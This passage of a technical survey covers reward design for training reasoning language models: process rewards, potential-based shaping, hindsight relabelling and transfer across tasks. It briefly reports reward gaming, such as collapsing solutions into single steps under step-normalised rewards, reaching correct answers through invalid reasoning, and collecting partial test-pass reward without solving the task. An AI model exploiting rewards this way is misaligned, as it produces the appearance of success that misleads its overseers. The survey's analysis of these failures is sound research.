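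Better process reward models can change the result. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared rewards based on known answers with rewards from two process reward models. Training with the chain-of-thought (CoT) version beat training with known answers on all six mathematics benchmarks, scoring 26.7% against 22.7% on the 2024 AIME, for example. The plain version did worse than known answers on five of the six. *ScalePRM* also found that dividing the reward by the number of steps encourages single-step solutions, much like the enormous step in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

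Elsewhere the results are mixed:

- *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wide range of process rewards all failed, across three model sizes and two datasets. A plausible reward for linear algebra looked quite different from one for logical inference.
- *BoT-GRPO* (2026) tried three ways of scoring steps on AIME problems. The only one that worked gave every step after the first mistake a score of 0. The other two left the model near its starting level.
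- *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) added a small reward for code that ran properly, which raised peak accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1%. A weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1 made performance worse, possibly because it discouraged the model from experimenting.
- *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the share of the reward that depended on the working. With none, the model got worse than before training at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of some observations. A share of 20% repaired this, while deductive problems gained most at 80%.
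- *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) added step credit to an answer key. After 50 training steps, this changed the score from 75.3 to 75.7 on one benchmark, from 14.8 to 12.9 on the 2024 AIME and from 9.2 to 13.1 on the 2025 AIME. Repeated evaluations of one model on the first benchmark differed by about a point, so its small gain means little.

Outcome rewards reinforce correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes an AIME problem for which a model reached the correct answer in 6 of 4,096 attempts, each time with invalid reasoning. Training on outcomes would reinforce all six of those attempts.

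*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this usually averages out. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Correct reasoning earns 0.64 more than this on average and incorrect reasoning 0.16 less, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. The argument depends on the model sometimes reasoning correctly, which it didn't do in the six successes above.

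### Step rewards in potential form

If the reward for a step is a difference in potential, a model gains nothing by padding its response with useless steps. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets the potential of a state to the outcome reward that a trial answer from that state would get. The paper repeats the proof of policy invariance for γ = 1 but presents it as an argument for the form of the reward, not a guarantee about the whole method. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, and one trial answer only approximates the state's value.

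*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as its potential. The differences in potential between steps cancel, leaving only the score of the finished text, so nobody has to score the intermediate steps. The paper states a theorem that the optimal policy doesn't change. However, policy invariance requires the final potential to be 0, and here it is the whole bonus. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would get equal rewards without the bonus, but with it their rewards differ by 0.7. The bonus therefore changes the task, though a designer may want that.

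The same issue arises in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), where a model edits a program over several turns. One reward was the change in the fraction of tests passed. These changes add up to the final fraction minus the initial one, so a model that took a program from passing no tests to passing 90% of them received a total reward of 0.9 without solving the task. The best runs used the sparse alternative, which gave a reward only when the model solved the task.

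Step rewards based on differences can also be sparse. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step by how much it changes the average accuracy of the solutions the model completes from that point. Most steps don't change this accuracy and earn 0, so the method gives them a discounted share of the next significant change.

A learner can get step scores from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model to predict outcomes using the logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities for a response. A response's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. Adding step labels to the training brought no improvement. Scoring steps this way is close to using a learned value function as the shaping signal. *Process Reinforcement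 through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) uses such scores in reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 15.1% over the model before that training. This figure doesn't compare the scores with outcome rewards.

### The prompt as a goal

A reasoning model trains on thousands of prompts and then has to answer new ones, much as a goal-conditioned policy trains on many goals. The prompt corresponds to the goal input. DeepSeek-R1, the company's later model, solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the model was trained.

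Whether training on checkable tasks helps with other kinds of task is a harder test. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for mathematics, code and logic. These are its scores on four tests outside those areas, compared with those of the pretrained model it started from:

| Test | Pretrained model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Working out what Chinese pronouns refer to (CLUEWSC) | 82.7 | 93.1 |
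| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Following instructions such as length limits (IF-Eval) | 58.6 | 46.6 |

The gains from training carried over to some tasks, but the model became worse at following instructions. After further training that included general tasks and learned rewards for helpfulness, the final R1 scored 83.3 on the test of instruction following. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared many reasoning models and also found that only some transferred their gains in mathematics to other areas.

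Prompts may help each other more when they share a solution method than when they share a topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained five models on worked solutions that shared either the topic or the method of the test problems. For example, a model trained on a probability problem solved by double counting could be tested on combinatorics problems solved by double counting, or on probability problems solved another way. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons. The study used supervised training, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

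### Relabelled instructions

Relabelling can also be applied to language agents. *AgentHER* (2026) takes a failed attempt and has one model write a new user request that the attempt satisfies perfectly. A second model checks every claim in the new request against the record of the attempt and rejects the request if any claim is unsupported. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports that relabelling raised success rates on all its benchmarks. Relabelling increased the share of successful examples from half to about two-thirds, but these examples went into a written knowledge base that the agent consults, so the result isn't evidence that relabelling improves the training of the policy itself.

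Giving failed attempts new instructions also changes which tasks the model practises. *Hindsight Planner* (2024) points out that failed attempts tend to satisfy requests that people seldom make, and that training on them can produce a suboptimal policy when there are few examples. It instead keeps the original instruction and uses a language model to rewrite the end of the attempt so that it succeeds.

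Relabelling works well for agents that change something in the world, such as a file or a room, but less well for calculations. If a model writes that 17 + 25 = 41, changing the question to 17 + 24 makes the answer right but leaves the working wrong.

### Where the comparison fails

Because of pretraining, language models start reinforcement learning with a far higher success rate than agents in the hardest robot tasks. Random actions never solved some of the robot-arm tasks, whereas DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. If every problem had that success rate, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one success 93% of the time. DeepSeek attributes the model's initial success to the mathematics and code in its pretraining data, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In Science News' *A look under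 the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly explains that if the right answer is already among the model's 15 most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely.

The success of outcome rewards here is therefore weak evidence that they would work on tasks where the hard part is succeeding for the first time. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores. But a different model of that size, pretrained for mathematics, later reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, so size alone doesn't explain the failures.

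Unlike a cell in the corridor, a prompt is also not a state to be reached. Cell 3 is both a place and a possible goal, so it can serve as a waypoint to cell 5. A mathematics problem is part of the state from the first word, and the response never turns into it. The verifier compares the answer with a key that the model can't see. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between an unfinished solution and the prompt, and an unfinished solution to one problem rarely solves another.
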